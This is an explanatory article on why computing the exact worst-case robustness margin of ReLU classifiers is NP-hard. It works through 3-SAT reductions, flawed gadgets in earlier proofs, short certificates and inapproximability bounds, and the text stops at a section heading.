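# Why the exact worst-case margin of a ReLU network is NP-hard to compute, and why certified training optimises a lower bound instead

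## The margin, its worst case and what a certificate proves

The worst-case margin of a classifier at an input is the smallest lead the correct class has over any other class when an adversary may change the input within a fixed limit. If the margin is positive, no allowed change can make the classifier err, so the classifier is robust at that input. This matters because image classifiers that do well on ordinary test pictures can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), computing the worst-case margin exactly is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast on every network and most computer scientists expect that none exists. People who train networks to be provably robust have therefore relied instead on a number that is quick to compute and never exceeds the worst-case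 margin.

### Scores, margins and the ball

A ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies the input vector by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector, and then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry of the result. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes the ReLU as a unit that turns on or off, giving 0 for a negative input and passing any other input through unchanged.

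The last layer outputs one score, or logit, per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a tie to the lowest-numbered class, while Albarghouthi assumes ties do not happen. The cautious convention is to count a tie as a failure and require a margin strictly above zero.

The score of class j at input x is f_j(x), and the correct class is y. The clean margin is f_y(x) minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the network classifies the unperturbed input correctly.

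The perturbation ball is the set of inputs the adversary may choose. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses the standard one, which contains every x' that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. This is a ball in the maximum norm, though its shape is a box. If the input is a picture, the adversary may lighten or darken all the pixels at once, each by at most ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) cautions that the ball makes the adversary's power explicit but is not a complete theory of which pictures look alike to people.

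The worst-case margin is then

m*(x) = the minimum of f_y(x') − f_j(x'), over all x' in the ball and all rival classes j ≠ y.

The two minimisations can be done in either order, so a solver can minimise over the ball for one rival class at a time. With ten classes, m*(x) is the smallest of the nine resulting minima. If all nine are positive, the correct class has the highest score at every point of the ball. Since x itself lies in the ball, the worst-case margin is never larger than the clean margin.

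Some definitions of robustness leave out the correct label. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call a classifier locally robust at x if it gives every point of the ball the same class as x. A network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere in the ball meets this definition, even though its margin is negative throughout. If x is correctly classified, the definition is equivalent to requiring a positive margin throughout the ball, except when classes tie.

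### A network with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). Let the correct class have the constant score 2.5, and let the only rival's score be the sum of the two neurons. The margin is

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The unperturbed input is the origin and ε is 1, so the ball is the square [−1, 1] by [−1, 1]. Both neurons output 0 at the origin, and the clean margin is 2.5.

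Finding the worst case means finding how large the rival's score can get on the square. Each neuron is either on or off, which leaves four cases:

- With both neurons on, the score is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- With only ReLU(x1 + x2) on, the score is x1 + x2, at most 2.
- With only ReLU(x1 − x2) on, it is x1 − x2, again at most 2.
- With both off, it is 0.

The rival's score therefore never exceeds 2, and the margin never drops below 0.5. The margin equals 0.5 at the point (1, 0), for instance, where each neuron outputs 1. So the worst-case margin is exactly 0.5, and the network is robust on the whole square.

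This was easy because two neurons give only four cases, but each additional neuron doubles the count. A network with 300 ReLUs, tiny by current standards, has 2^300 on/off patterns, about 2 × 10^90. Many of them cannot occur inside a given ball, and good solvers skip most of the rest, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the work on every network.

### What the sign of each margin proves

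There are two cheap ways to get at the worst-case margin, one from above and one from below.

An attack is a search for a bad point. The usual kind, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the network's loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer), and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. The lowest margin the search comes across is the attacked margin. It is the true margin at a real point of the ball, so it cannot be smaller than the minimum. A certified margin comes from a proof instead: some calculation over the whole ball at once yields a number that the margin provably never goes below. Hence

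certified margin ≤ worst-case margin ≤ attacked margin.

A positive certified margin proves that the network is robust. A negative attacked margin proves that it is not, because the attack has found an input that the network misclassifies. A positive attacked margin is inconclusive because the attack may have missed such an input, and a negative certified margin is inconclusive because the bound may be loose. Only the sign of the worst-case margin always shows whether the network is robust.

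The two-neuron network can illustrate both kinds of inconclusive result. If we enlarge the square to [−1.5, 1.5] by [−1.5, 1.5], the point (1.5, 0) has margin 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the network is no longer robust. But a gradient search that starts at (−0.5, 0) never moves, because both neurons are off there and the gradient is zero. The attacked margin is therefore 2.5, which wrongly suggests that the network is robust. The margin is flat in this way on a quarter of the square, so a few random restarts would almost certainly find a point with negative margin. For networks with thousands of inputs, there is no general rule for how many restarts are enough.

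For the bound, go back to the original square. Each neuron taken separately can reach 2, so a crude calculation allows the rival a score of 4 and gives a certified margin of 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. That is a correct lower bound, and it fails to certify a network that is in fact robust. (No single point makes both neurons equal 2, and the crude calculation overlooks this.)

Attacks can give estimates very close to the exact margin. Marro and Lombardi combined seven attacks on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR10, two standard image collections, and compared the distance to the nearest adversarial example they found with the exact distance. The average overestimate was between 2.04% and 4.65%. This is good evidence that attacks are accurate on networks of that size, but establishing it required exact solutions, and an average does not certify any particular input.

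Papers on this subject use different sign conventions. *CTBENCH* (2024) subtracts the correct score from the rival score, so a verifier computes an upper bound and certifies the input if that bound is negative. Other papers use the loss, which rises as the margin falls. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), attacks therefore give lower bounds on the worst-case loss, and the certificate is an upper bound. Both conventions express the same inequalities with the direction reversed. *CTBENCH* also defines certified accuracy, the usual measure for a whole network, as the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust.

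A verifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches the right answer. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) calls a method sound and complete if it finds the exact minimum margin, and sound but not complete if it only provides a lower bound. A procedure that certified an input whenever an attack failed would not be sound. Papers use the word "verifier" differently. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) applies it to any method that produces lower bounds, whereas De Palma separates complete verifiers, which compute the exact minimum, from incomplete ones, which compute something that takes less computation.

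The phrase "minimum certified margin" is ambiguous for the same reason. It can be read as the worst-case margin, the exact minimum over the ball, which determines whether an input is robust and is NP-hard to compute. Strictly, a certified margin is a lower bound on that minimum, designed to be fast to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses "certified" for the guaranteed lower bound and "minimum" for the exact value.

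### Distance instead of margin

The minimum in Weng and colleagues' paper, however, is a distance rather than a margin. This minimum adversarial distortion, r0, is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Marro and Lombardi call it the decision boundary distance, and Zhao calls it the local robust radius.

For a correctly classified input, the two quantities carry nearly the same information. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so the worst-case margin cannot increase as the radius grows. It is positive for every radius below r0 and stops being positive there. A method that determines the margin's sign can therefore be used to find r0 by bisection. The search starts with one radius at which the network is robust and one at which it is not, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the change. Ten rounds narrow the interval about a thousandfold.

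In the two-neuron example, the four cases on a square of half-width ε give a worst-case margin of 2.5 − 2ε. The margin is 0.5 at radius 1 and −1.5 at radius 2, so r0 lies between 1 and 2. At the midpoint, 1.5, the margin is −0.5, so r0 lies between 1 and 1.5. At the next midpoint, 1.25, the margin is zero, so r0 is 1.25.

The distortion has a practical advantage over the margin because it does not depend on the scale of the last layer. Multiplying all the weights and constants in that layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but the network's decisions and the distortion stay the same. The sizes of margins are therefore hard to compare between networks, and mostly their sign matters.

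### Why the sign alone is hard

Complexity theory mainly studies decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions that can be asked of infinitely many possible inputs. Here an input consists of a ReLU network with rational weights, a point x with its label, and a radius ε. The attack question is whether the ball contains a point where the margin is zero or negative. The robustness question is whether the margin is positive everywhere in the ball, so its answer is always the opposite of the answer to the attack question.

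A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length in bits. It is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. It is in coNP if every no answer has such a proof.

The attack question is in NP, so the robustness question is in coNP. An adversarial input can serve as the proof for the attack question, since one can run the network on it and check the result. But inputs are real numbers, so one must also show that some adversarial input can be written down with reasonably few digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the original argument, given by Katz and colleagues in 2017, lacked such a bound, and repairs it with linear programming, the problem of satisfying a list of linear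 inequalities, for which polynomial-time algorithms exist. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, uses a different proof object: the on/off state of every ReLU, together with the rival class that wins. Once those states are fixed, the whole network is affine, as in each of the four cases above, and a linear program can check whether an adversarial input with that pattern exists. Marro and Lombardi avoid the difficulty by considering only inputs with a fixed number of bits, as in an actual image file.

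A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. The reduction turns any fast algorithm for B into one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Marro and Lombardi extended the theorem of Katz and colleagues, proving by a reduction from logic formulas that the attack question is NP-complete. The robustness question is therefore coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) makes the same point about the "for every input" question, which complete verifiers answer.

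Much of the literature uses these terms more loosely. Weng and colleagues write that verifying robustness is NP-complete, and De Palma uses the same term for computing the exact minimum. Strictly, it is the yes-or-no attack question that is NP-complete. Computing m* produces a number, so the right term for that task is NP-hard.

If we could compute m* in polynomial time, we could answer the attack question by checking whether m* is above zero, and so solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Computing m* is therefore at least as hard as deciding its sign. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) uses the same argument for worst-case perturbations in general, going from an NP-complete decision problem to an NP-hard optimisation problem.

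Computing the worst-case margin m* is not much harder than computing its sign. Subtracting a constant t from the correct class's score lowers every margin by t, so the sign of the new worst case shows whether m* is above t. In the two-neuron example, the new worst case is positive for t = 0.4 and negative for t = 0.6, so m* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Bisection on t recovers m* to any desired number of digits.

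NP-hardness is a statement about ReLU networks as a class. It does not imply that any particular network is difficult, as the two-neuron example shows, or establish how common difficult networks are among those people actually train. A polynomial-time algorithm for the worst-case margin would exist if P = NP, so ruling one out depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. That conjecture remains unproved, although in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, long regarded as a warm-up for it.

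## How a logic formula becomes a network: the proof of NP-hardness

The proof turns a logic formula into a ReLU network and a perturbation ball, so that the network is non-robust exactly when some choice of truth values makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-complete, so finding the sign of the worst-case margin is NP-hard.

The problem about formulas is called 3-SAT. A formula has variables X1, X2 and so on, each either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, written ¬X1 for "not X1". A clause joins three literals with "or", so it is true if at least one of them is true. The formula joins its clauses with "and", so it is true only if every clause is. 3-SAT asks whether any assignment of truth values makes the whole formula true, in which case the formula is satisfiable. Bollig uses this example:

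(X1 or X2 or X3) and (¬X1 or X2 or ¬X3) and (¬X2 or X3 or X4).

The formula is satisfiable. If X2 and X3 are true and the other two variables are false, X2 makes the first two clauses true and X3 makes the third true. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the formula. Finding one that satisfies it can be much harder, because n variables have 2^n assignments and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every formula.

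### Gadgets for "not", "or" and "and"

An appendix to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduces 3-SAT to a question about ReLU networks. The network has one input per variable, which we assume for now is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). Small pieces of the network, called gadgets, compute the logical connectives.

Negation is the affine map 1 − x. It turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

For a clause with literal values q1, q2 and q3, the "or" gadget computes

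y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

If all three literals are 0, the maximum is 1 and y is 0. If one literal is 1, the maximum is 0 and y is 1. If two or three literals are 1, the second entry of the maximum is negative, so the ReLU sets it to 0 and y is still 1. An affine function could not do this, because its output would keep changing as the number of true literals rose from one to three.

The network represents "and" by adding up the clauses' outputs. If the formula has k clauses, the total equals k only if every clause is true. In Bollig's formula, the assignment with X2 and X3 true gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If all four variables are false, the first clause outputs 0 and the total is 2.

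So as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, the output can reach k exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network needs only a few neurons per clause, and a program can construct it in time proportional to the length of the formula.

### The trouble with fractions

A network's inputs are real numbers, however, and a perturbation ball that contains 0 and 1 also contains everything in between. Linear inequalities cannot restrict the inputs to the truth values 0 and 1, because if two points satisfy them, so does every point on the line segment between the two.

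The "or" gadget can fail on fractional inputs. If every input is 1/2, every literal is also 1/2, negated or not. The literals of each clause then add up to 1.5, and the gadget outputs 1 − max(0, −0.5) = 1. Every clause therefore counts as true, even when no assignment satisfies the formula.

Katz and colleagues saw that they needed a guard against fractions. For each input x they added a gadget that computes

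max(0, η − x) + max(0, x − 1 + η)

for a very small number η, and they required its output to lie between 0 and η. The intention was that only inputs within η of 0 or 1 would pass. To allow for the small deviations that remained, they relaxed the final test, so that the sum had to lie between k(1 − η) and k. The arithmetic of that step is correct. A clause whose three literals are all near 0 outputs at most 3η, which keeps the sum at or below k − 1 + 3η, and this is less than k(1 − η) if η is below 1/(k + 3).

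The guard does not work. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that for any η up to 1/2, its output lies between 0 and η for every x from 0 to 1. With η = 0.05, the output falls from 0.05 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.05, stays there until x = 0.95, and climbs back to 0.05 at x = 1, so the value 1/2 passes. The point with all inputs at 1/2 therefore always meets the conditions, and the reduction as printed returns "yes" for every formula, even unsatisfiable ones.

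Sälzer and Lange replaced the guard with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2.

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so the whole expression is 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1. Requiring every guard to output 0 forces the inputs to be truth values, and the other gadgets then behave as intended. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile published a slightly different repair of the same gadget in a longer version of their paper in 2021.

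Nobody seems to have doubted the theorem itself, and Sälzer and Lange say there is no reason to. But the mistake was easy to make. They found a related one in another published proof, by Ruan and colleagues, which used the sign of a number as its truth value. The numbers −3 and −1 then both count as false, but if the network adds 2 to each, they become −1, which is still false, and 1, which is true.

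A smaller gap was that the gadgets contain hidden neurons that pass their input on unchanged, whereas most real networks apply ReLU in every hidden neuron. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange's longer version, replaces each of these neurons with two ReLUs, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

### From reachable outputs to a margin

The repaired theorem is about reachability, that is, whether some allowed input makes the outputs satisfy a list of linear conditions at once. In the reduction above, the conditions are that every guard outputs 0 and the clause sum equals k. A hardness proof for robustness has much less freedom, because it can use only one condition for each rival class, that the rival's score is at least the correct class's score.

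Sälzer and Lange came close with a variant that has one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables it computes

y = (sum over variables of |x_i − 1/2|) − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)).

If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is 0 only if every clause is true. So y can reach n/2 if the formula is satisfiable, and stays below n/2 otherwise. If we give the correct class the constant score n/2 and the rival the score y, the worst-case margin is zero for a satisfiable formula and positive for any other.

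This is already a robustness question, but it depends on counting a tie as a failure, and the proof does not establish how far above zero the margin stays if the formula is unsatisfiable.

### Four ReLUs per clause

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a network without either drawback. The paper was written mainly to show that the problem stays hard when random noise is added to the weights, but it also gives a short, complete proof of the basic result.

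There is again one input per variable, now anywhere between 0 and 1. A literal has the value x_i, or 1 − x_i if it is negated. Each clause gets four neurons, all in the same hidden layer:

- Three literal neurons, one for each literal, compute ReLU(literal − 1/2). Each has output weight 2/3.
- One overflow neuron computes ReLU(A − 1/3), where A is the average of the clause's three literal values. It has output weight −1.

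The rival's score g(x) is the weighted sum of all these neurons. A formula with k clauses needs 4k ReLUs, each hidden neuron has at most three inputs, and all weights lie between −1 and 1.

At a corner of the cube, where every input is 0 or 1, each true literal adds 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 to the score. The overflow neuron takes back whatever exceeds 1/3 in total:

| True literals in the clause | Literal neurons add | Overflow neuron subtracts | Clause contributes |
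|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A true clause therefore contributes 1/3 and a false one contributes 0. If an assignment leaves u clauses false, the score at its corner is (k − u)/3.

We still have to deal with the fractional inputs, which caused the trouble before. Soltanalian proves that if we start at any point of the cube and round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with 1/2 going to 1, g never decreases. The proof adds up all the clauses before comparing, but the same calculation works for one clause at a time, which is easier to follow.

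Let d be the distance from an input to the nearer of 0 and 1. Since ReLU(z) is half of z + |z|, and the distance from a literal's value to 1/2 is 1/2 − d, a literal neuron contributes

(2/3) · ReLU(literal − 1/2) = (literal − d)/3.

For instance, a literal with value 0.8 has d = 0.2 and contributes 0.2, while a literal with value 0.3 has d = 0.3 and contributes nothing.

Write D for the sum of the three distances in a clause. Its literal neurons together contribute A − D/3. Subtracting the overflow neuron turns A into the smaller of A and 1/3, so the whole clause contributes

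min(A, 1/3) − D/3.

Now compare this with the contribution after rounding. There are two cases:

- If the clause is true after rounding, it then contributes 1/3. Before rounding it contributed at most 1/3 − D/3, which is no more.
- If the clause is false after rounding, all three literals have rounded down to 0. Each literal's value was then equal to its distance d, so A = D/3. The contribution before rounding was min(D/3, 1/3) − D/3, which is never above 0, and after rounding it is 0.

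No clause's value decreases, so g doesn't decrease either. At the point where every input is 1/2, where the "or" gadget failed, each clause has A = 1/2 and D = 3/2, so it now contributes 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

It follows that g reaches its maximum over the cube at a corner, and

max g = (k − u*)/3,

where u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Soltanalian also tested the formula numerically on 18 random 3-SAT instances with up to 47 clauses. An exact solver's maxima agreed with it to within about 10^−14. The proof does not need this evidence, but the test would probably have exposed a slip like the one in the 2017 guard.

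To make the network a classifier, give the correct class the constant score (k − 1/2)/3 and the rival the score g(x). The worst-case margin is then

m* = (k − 1/2)/3 − (k − u*)/3 = (u* − 1/2)/3.

The worst-case margin is −1/6 if the formula is satisfiable and at least +1/6 if it is not. The margin is never zero, so it does not matter how one treats ties.

The cube is also a perturbation ball in the maximum norm, with radius 1/2 and its centre at the point where all inputs are 1/2. If the centre is the unperturbed input, g is −k/6 there and the clean margin is k/2 − 1/6, which is positive. So the classifier is right at the unperturbed input, and the question is whether an allowed change can make it wrong.

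The argument does not depend on the radius being 1/2, which on pixel values between 0 and 1 would let an adversary turn mid-grey into black or white. For a ball of radius ε, the first layer can multiply deviations from the centre by 1/(2ε), and the network then produces exactly the same scores over the ball as it did over the cube. For the radius 8/255, which is common in experiments on images, the factor is about 16.

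The exact margin also contains more information than its sign. Rearranging the equation gives u* = 3m* + 1/2, so a fast way to compute m* would let us quickly find the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy, even for unsatisfiable formulas.

### Eight clauses on three variables

The smallest interesting case has three variables and all eight ways of placing the negations:

- X1 or X2 or X3
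- X1 or X2 or ¬X3
- X1 or ¬X2 or X3
- X1 or ¬X2 or ¬X3
- ¬X1 or X2 or X3
- ¬X1 or X2 or ¬X3
- ¬X1 or ¬X2 or X3
- ¬X1 or ¬X2 or ¬X3

Each clause is false for exactly one assignment, the one that makes all three of its literals false. There are also eight assignments, so each falsifies exactly one clause. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, with u* = 1.

The network has 32 hidden neurons. Its rival score is at most 7/3 and the correct class scores (8 − 1/2)/3 = 2.5, so the worst-case margin is 2.5 − 7/3 = 1/6. The margin is positive, so the network is robust.

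At the corner (0, 0, 0), the 12 negated literals are true and add 1/3 each, for a total of 4. Three clauses have two true literals each, so their overflow neurons subtract 1/3 each. One clause has three, so its overflow neuron subtracts 2/3. The score is 4 − 5/3 = 7/3, which matches the formula.

Replacing the clause "X1 or X2 or X3", the only one that is false at (0, 0, 0), with a second copy of "¬X1 or ¬X2 or ¬X3" makes all eight clauses true at that point. The rival's score there rises to 8/3, and the worst-case margin falls to 2.5 − 8/3 = −1/6. The margin at the centre is 23/6 for both networks, but only the original is robust.

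The altered network also shows why an attack can miss. Its margins at the corners are:

| Corner | Rival score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 8/3 | −1/6 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1/2 |
| each of the other six | 7/3 | 1/6 |

By the rounding argument, each corner has the highest rival score in its own eighth of the cube. A search that only accepts increases in the rival score can therefore stop at any of the eight corners, and the margin is positive at seven of them. Random sampling does not help much either. Every clause contributes at most 1/3 − D/3, so the margin can be zero or negative only where x1 + x2 + x3 is at most 1/16, a region that fills less than one part in 24,000 of the cube.

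Trying all the corners is easy with three variables, but n variables give 2^n corners. Finding a corner with a negative margin is the same task as finding a satisfying assignment.

Soltanalian mentions a similar construction that starts from the maximum-cut problem instead of a logic formula. The task in that problem is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The network has one input per point, and for each edge it adds ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i), which equals |x_i − x_j|. The score is convex in each input when the others are fixed, so it is largest when that input is 0 or 1. The maximum over the cube is therefore the size of the largest cut. For a triangle it is 2, since any division of three points into two groups leaves at least one edge uncut.

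### Why an adversarial input is a short enough proof

The clause network shows that the attack question is NP-hard. To be NP-complete, it must also be in NP.

Katz and colleagues' argument for this used the adversarial input as the short proof but did not limit how many digits it could have. This problem does not arise for the altered network above, because its adversarial input is (0, 0, 0).

But the gap was real, because if neurons could square their inputs, a network could impose a condition such as x² = 2, whose solutions, √2 and −√2, have no finite expansion. Even with ReLUs, the number of digits can grow with the network. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) stores an entire truth assignment in the base-4 digits of a single input, using 1 for true and 3 for false, so an input that encodes n variables has n digits after the point.

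For ReLU networks, Sälzer and Lange showed that the growth is never worse than polynomial. Their proof goes through the on/off states of the neurons:

1. Guess for each ReLU whether it is on or off.
2. If a neuron is on, require its input to be at least 0 and its output to equal its input. If it is off, require its input to be at most 0 and its output to be 0.
3. Add the inequalities that describe the ball, and the condition that the rival's score reaches the correct one.

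The result is a linear program whose size is proportional to the network's, so checking it is fast. If an adversarial input exists, the on/off pattern it produces makes the program solvable; otherwise no pattern does. A pattern that makes the program solvable therefore proves that an adversarial input exists, and for the eight-clause network it is 32 bits long.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* adds that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the size of the program. So whenever adversarial inputs exist, at least one of them is this short. The certificate that Katz and colleagues had proposed was therefore valid, but they had not given the argument for it. According to Sälzer and Lange, the 2021 version of *Reluplex* still lacked that argument.

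This method relies on the ball having flat sides. Wurm notes that it fails for a Euclidean ball, because the curved boundary makes the constraints nonlinear.

Marro and Lombardi's NP-completeness result covers the maximum norm and a family of other norms, including the Euclidean norm. It extends to norms with a curved boundary because their inputs have a fixed number of bits. They also cover targeted attacks, in which the adversary wants one particular wrong class. Their main subject is training for robustness, which is a still harder problem.

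Their reduction starts from the same cube and the same centre, but the network does the rounding itself. It uses a step function made from two ReLUs,

(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ))/μ,

where μ is the smallest gap between two possible values. The function is 0 up to z = 0 and 1 from z = μ onwards. After rounding, the network evaluates the formula. It assigns class 1 to an input if the rounded values satisfy the formula, and class 0 otherwise. The centre is a special case that always gets class 0, so an adversarial example exists exactly if the formula is satisfiable.

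This proof is sound for digital inputs, but it would fail over the real numbers, because an input could fall on the slope between 0 and μ, where the step function outputs a fraction. It also needs weights as large as 1/μ. Soltanalian's network works over the real numbers and doesn't need such large weights.

### Why short proofs of robustness are not expected

Wurm proved directly that the robustness question is coNP-complete for real inputs and the maximum norm. The proof is a chain of reductions that includes the problem of deciding whether two networks compute the same function. The last reduction uses a ball of infinite radius, but the clause network gives the same hardness for a ball of finite radius.

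Because the attack question is NP-complete, a short proof can always show that a network is not robust. For the altered eight-clause network, that proof is an input of three zeros, which anyone can check by running the network once. The robustness question is coNP-complete, and proving that a clause network is robust means proving that its formula has no satisfying assignment. No known method gives a short proof of this for every unsatisfiable formula.

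If every robust network had a short proof of its robustness that a fast program could check, the robustness question would be in NP. Every problem in coNP reduces to this question, so all of coNP would be in NP too, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists expect them to be different. NP ≠ coNP is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because if P and NP were equal, NP and coNP would also be equal.

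If NP and coNP differ, some robust networks have no short certificate of robustness, so a verifier could not find one even with unlimited time. This limit applies even to complete verifiers, of which *Iterated Narrow Networks* gives Marabou and α,β-CROWN as examples.

Particular networks can still have short proofs of robustness. For the original eight-clause network, the rounding argument and eight evaluations are enough. A positive certified margin is also a short proof if the bound is quick to compute. Unless P = NP, however, no polynomial-time lower bound can be positive for every robust network, because it would decide the robustness question in polynomial time.

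The two eight-clause networks give a simple example of a bound that fails. Suppose we bound each neuron separately, as in the crude calculation for the two-neuron network. Both networks have 24 literal neurons that can each add at most 1/3 to the rival's score, and the overflow neurons might subtract nothing. The upper bound on the rival's score is then 24 × 1/3 = 8, which gives a certified margin of 2.5 − 8 = −5.5. This bound is correct for both networks, but it doesn't distinguish the robust one from the one that isn't.

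## How far the hardness extends: approximation, small networks and random noise

On the eight-clause networks, the crude bound was too low by more than 5, although the true margins were only 1/6 and −1/6. NP-hardness alone does not imply that a fast bound must be this poor, because many NP-hard problems are easy to solve approximately. In the maximum-cut problem, for instance, assigning each point to one of two groups at random cuts half the edges on average, which is at least half the maximum. But theorems now show that the margin is hard even to approximate, that hard cases exist among small networks, and that they persist when the weights are slightly noisy. Most of these theorems assume nothing beyond P ≠ NP.

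### Bounds that are always nearly right

To rule out approximation, we need formulas that are either satisfiable or far from it. Suppose every clause contains three different variables. A random assignment then makes each clause false with probability 1/8, so some assignment satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. In 2001 Johan Håstad proved that, for any fixed share above 7/8, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies that share of the clauses. Soltanalian uses this theorem with a share of 9/10, so the smallest number of false clauses, u*, is either 0 or at least k/10, where k is the number of clauses.

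The clause network has worst-case margin m* = (u* − 1/2)/3. If the formula is satisfiable, m* is −1/6. If it is far from satisfiable, m* is at least k/30 − 1/6, so the two cases differ by at least k/30.

Now suppose a polynomial-time method produced a certified margin that was always less than k/30 below the true one. For a satisfiable formula the certified margin would be at most −1/6, since it never exceeds m*. For a formula far from satisfiable it would be above −1/6. Comparing it with −1/6 would therefore separate the two kinds of formula in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. (For an estimate that can err in both directions, the same argument works with k/60.)

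So unless P = NP, every fast bound is at least k/30 too low on some clause networks. There must be infinitely many of these networks, because a lookup table could correct the bound on a finite number. Each network has 4k ReLUs, so the error grows in proportion to the number of neurons. With 3,000 clauses and 12,000 neurons, the error is at least 100, and the clean margin is about 1,500. These numbers are meaningful only because all the weights lie between −1 and 1. Without that limit, rescaling the last layer would rescale every error.

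A share closer to 7/8 raises the constant from 1/30 to any value below 1/24. It cannot go higher, because a method that always returns −1/6, without looking at the formula, is already about as accurate as any fast method can guarantee to be. Each clause contributes at most 1/3 to the rival's score, so −1/6 is a correct lower bound on the margin of every clause network, and because u* is at most k/8, the bound is at most k/24 too low. The robust eight-clause network reaches this maximum error, which is 8/24, or 1/3.

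The crude bound from the last section, which treats each neuron separately, is much worse than that. It gives −2k/3 − 1/6, which is at least 2k/3 too low. The hardness result therefore leaves room to reduce the error by a factor of 16 on these networks.

A formula far from satisfiable gives a network with a margin of at least k/30 − 1/6, which is large when k is large. If some fast, sound bound were positive for all of these networks, its sign would again distinguish these formulas from satisfiable ones. Every fast, sound verifier must therefore fail to certify some networks whose margin is well above zero and grows with their size, so looseness is not limited to networks that are barely robust.

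### Factors and distances

Approximation guarantees often bound the error by a factor instead of a fixed amount. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum of a ReLU network over a region with flat sides, such as a box, within any factor, even a factor of a million.

This follows because it is already hard to decide whether the maximum of their networks is above zero. An estimate within a factor of a million of a positive number is itself positive, so an algorithm with any such guarantee would also determine the sign. We learn little from this about the size of errors, since a bound can be off by a tiny amount and still have the wrong sign when the true value is close to zero. The k/30 result is more informative about error size.

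Suppose the nearest adversarial input is at distance r0, and a method guarantees that none lies within radius r. The method's approximation ratio is r0/r, which would be 1 for a perfect method. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio better than about ln n on networks with n neurons. The theorem is about L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs. It describes what happens as n grows and does not apply to any one network size.

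The proof reduces from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that every element is in at least one chosen set. A greedy method, which keeps taking the set with the most uncovered elements, comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum, and earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time method does essentially better unless P = NP. The L1 distance suits this problem because, if switching on one input adds 1 to the distance, the total distance is the number of inputs switched on.

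The logarithm comes from set cover, and it is not a limit on how badly distances can behave. A small change to the clause network gives a much larger factor, and for the maximum norm too:

1. Put a layer in front that clips every input to the range from 0 to 1, using ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).
2. Add the term ReLU(x1 − R) to the rival's score, where R is a very large number.

If the formula is satisfiable, some corner of the cube is adversarial, at distance 1/2 from the centre. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the clipped part of the network never raises the rival's score enough, so an adversary has to push x1 beyond R. A method that was always within a factor of R of the true distance would therefore be enough to distinguish the two cases. R can be a million or a trillion, since writing it down takes only a few digits. The construction also works for the L1 distance, where the corner's distance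 from the centre is half the number of inputs and R has to be correspondingly larger.

### One hidden layer

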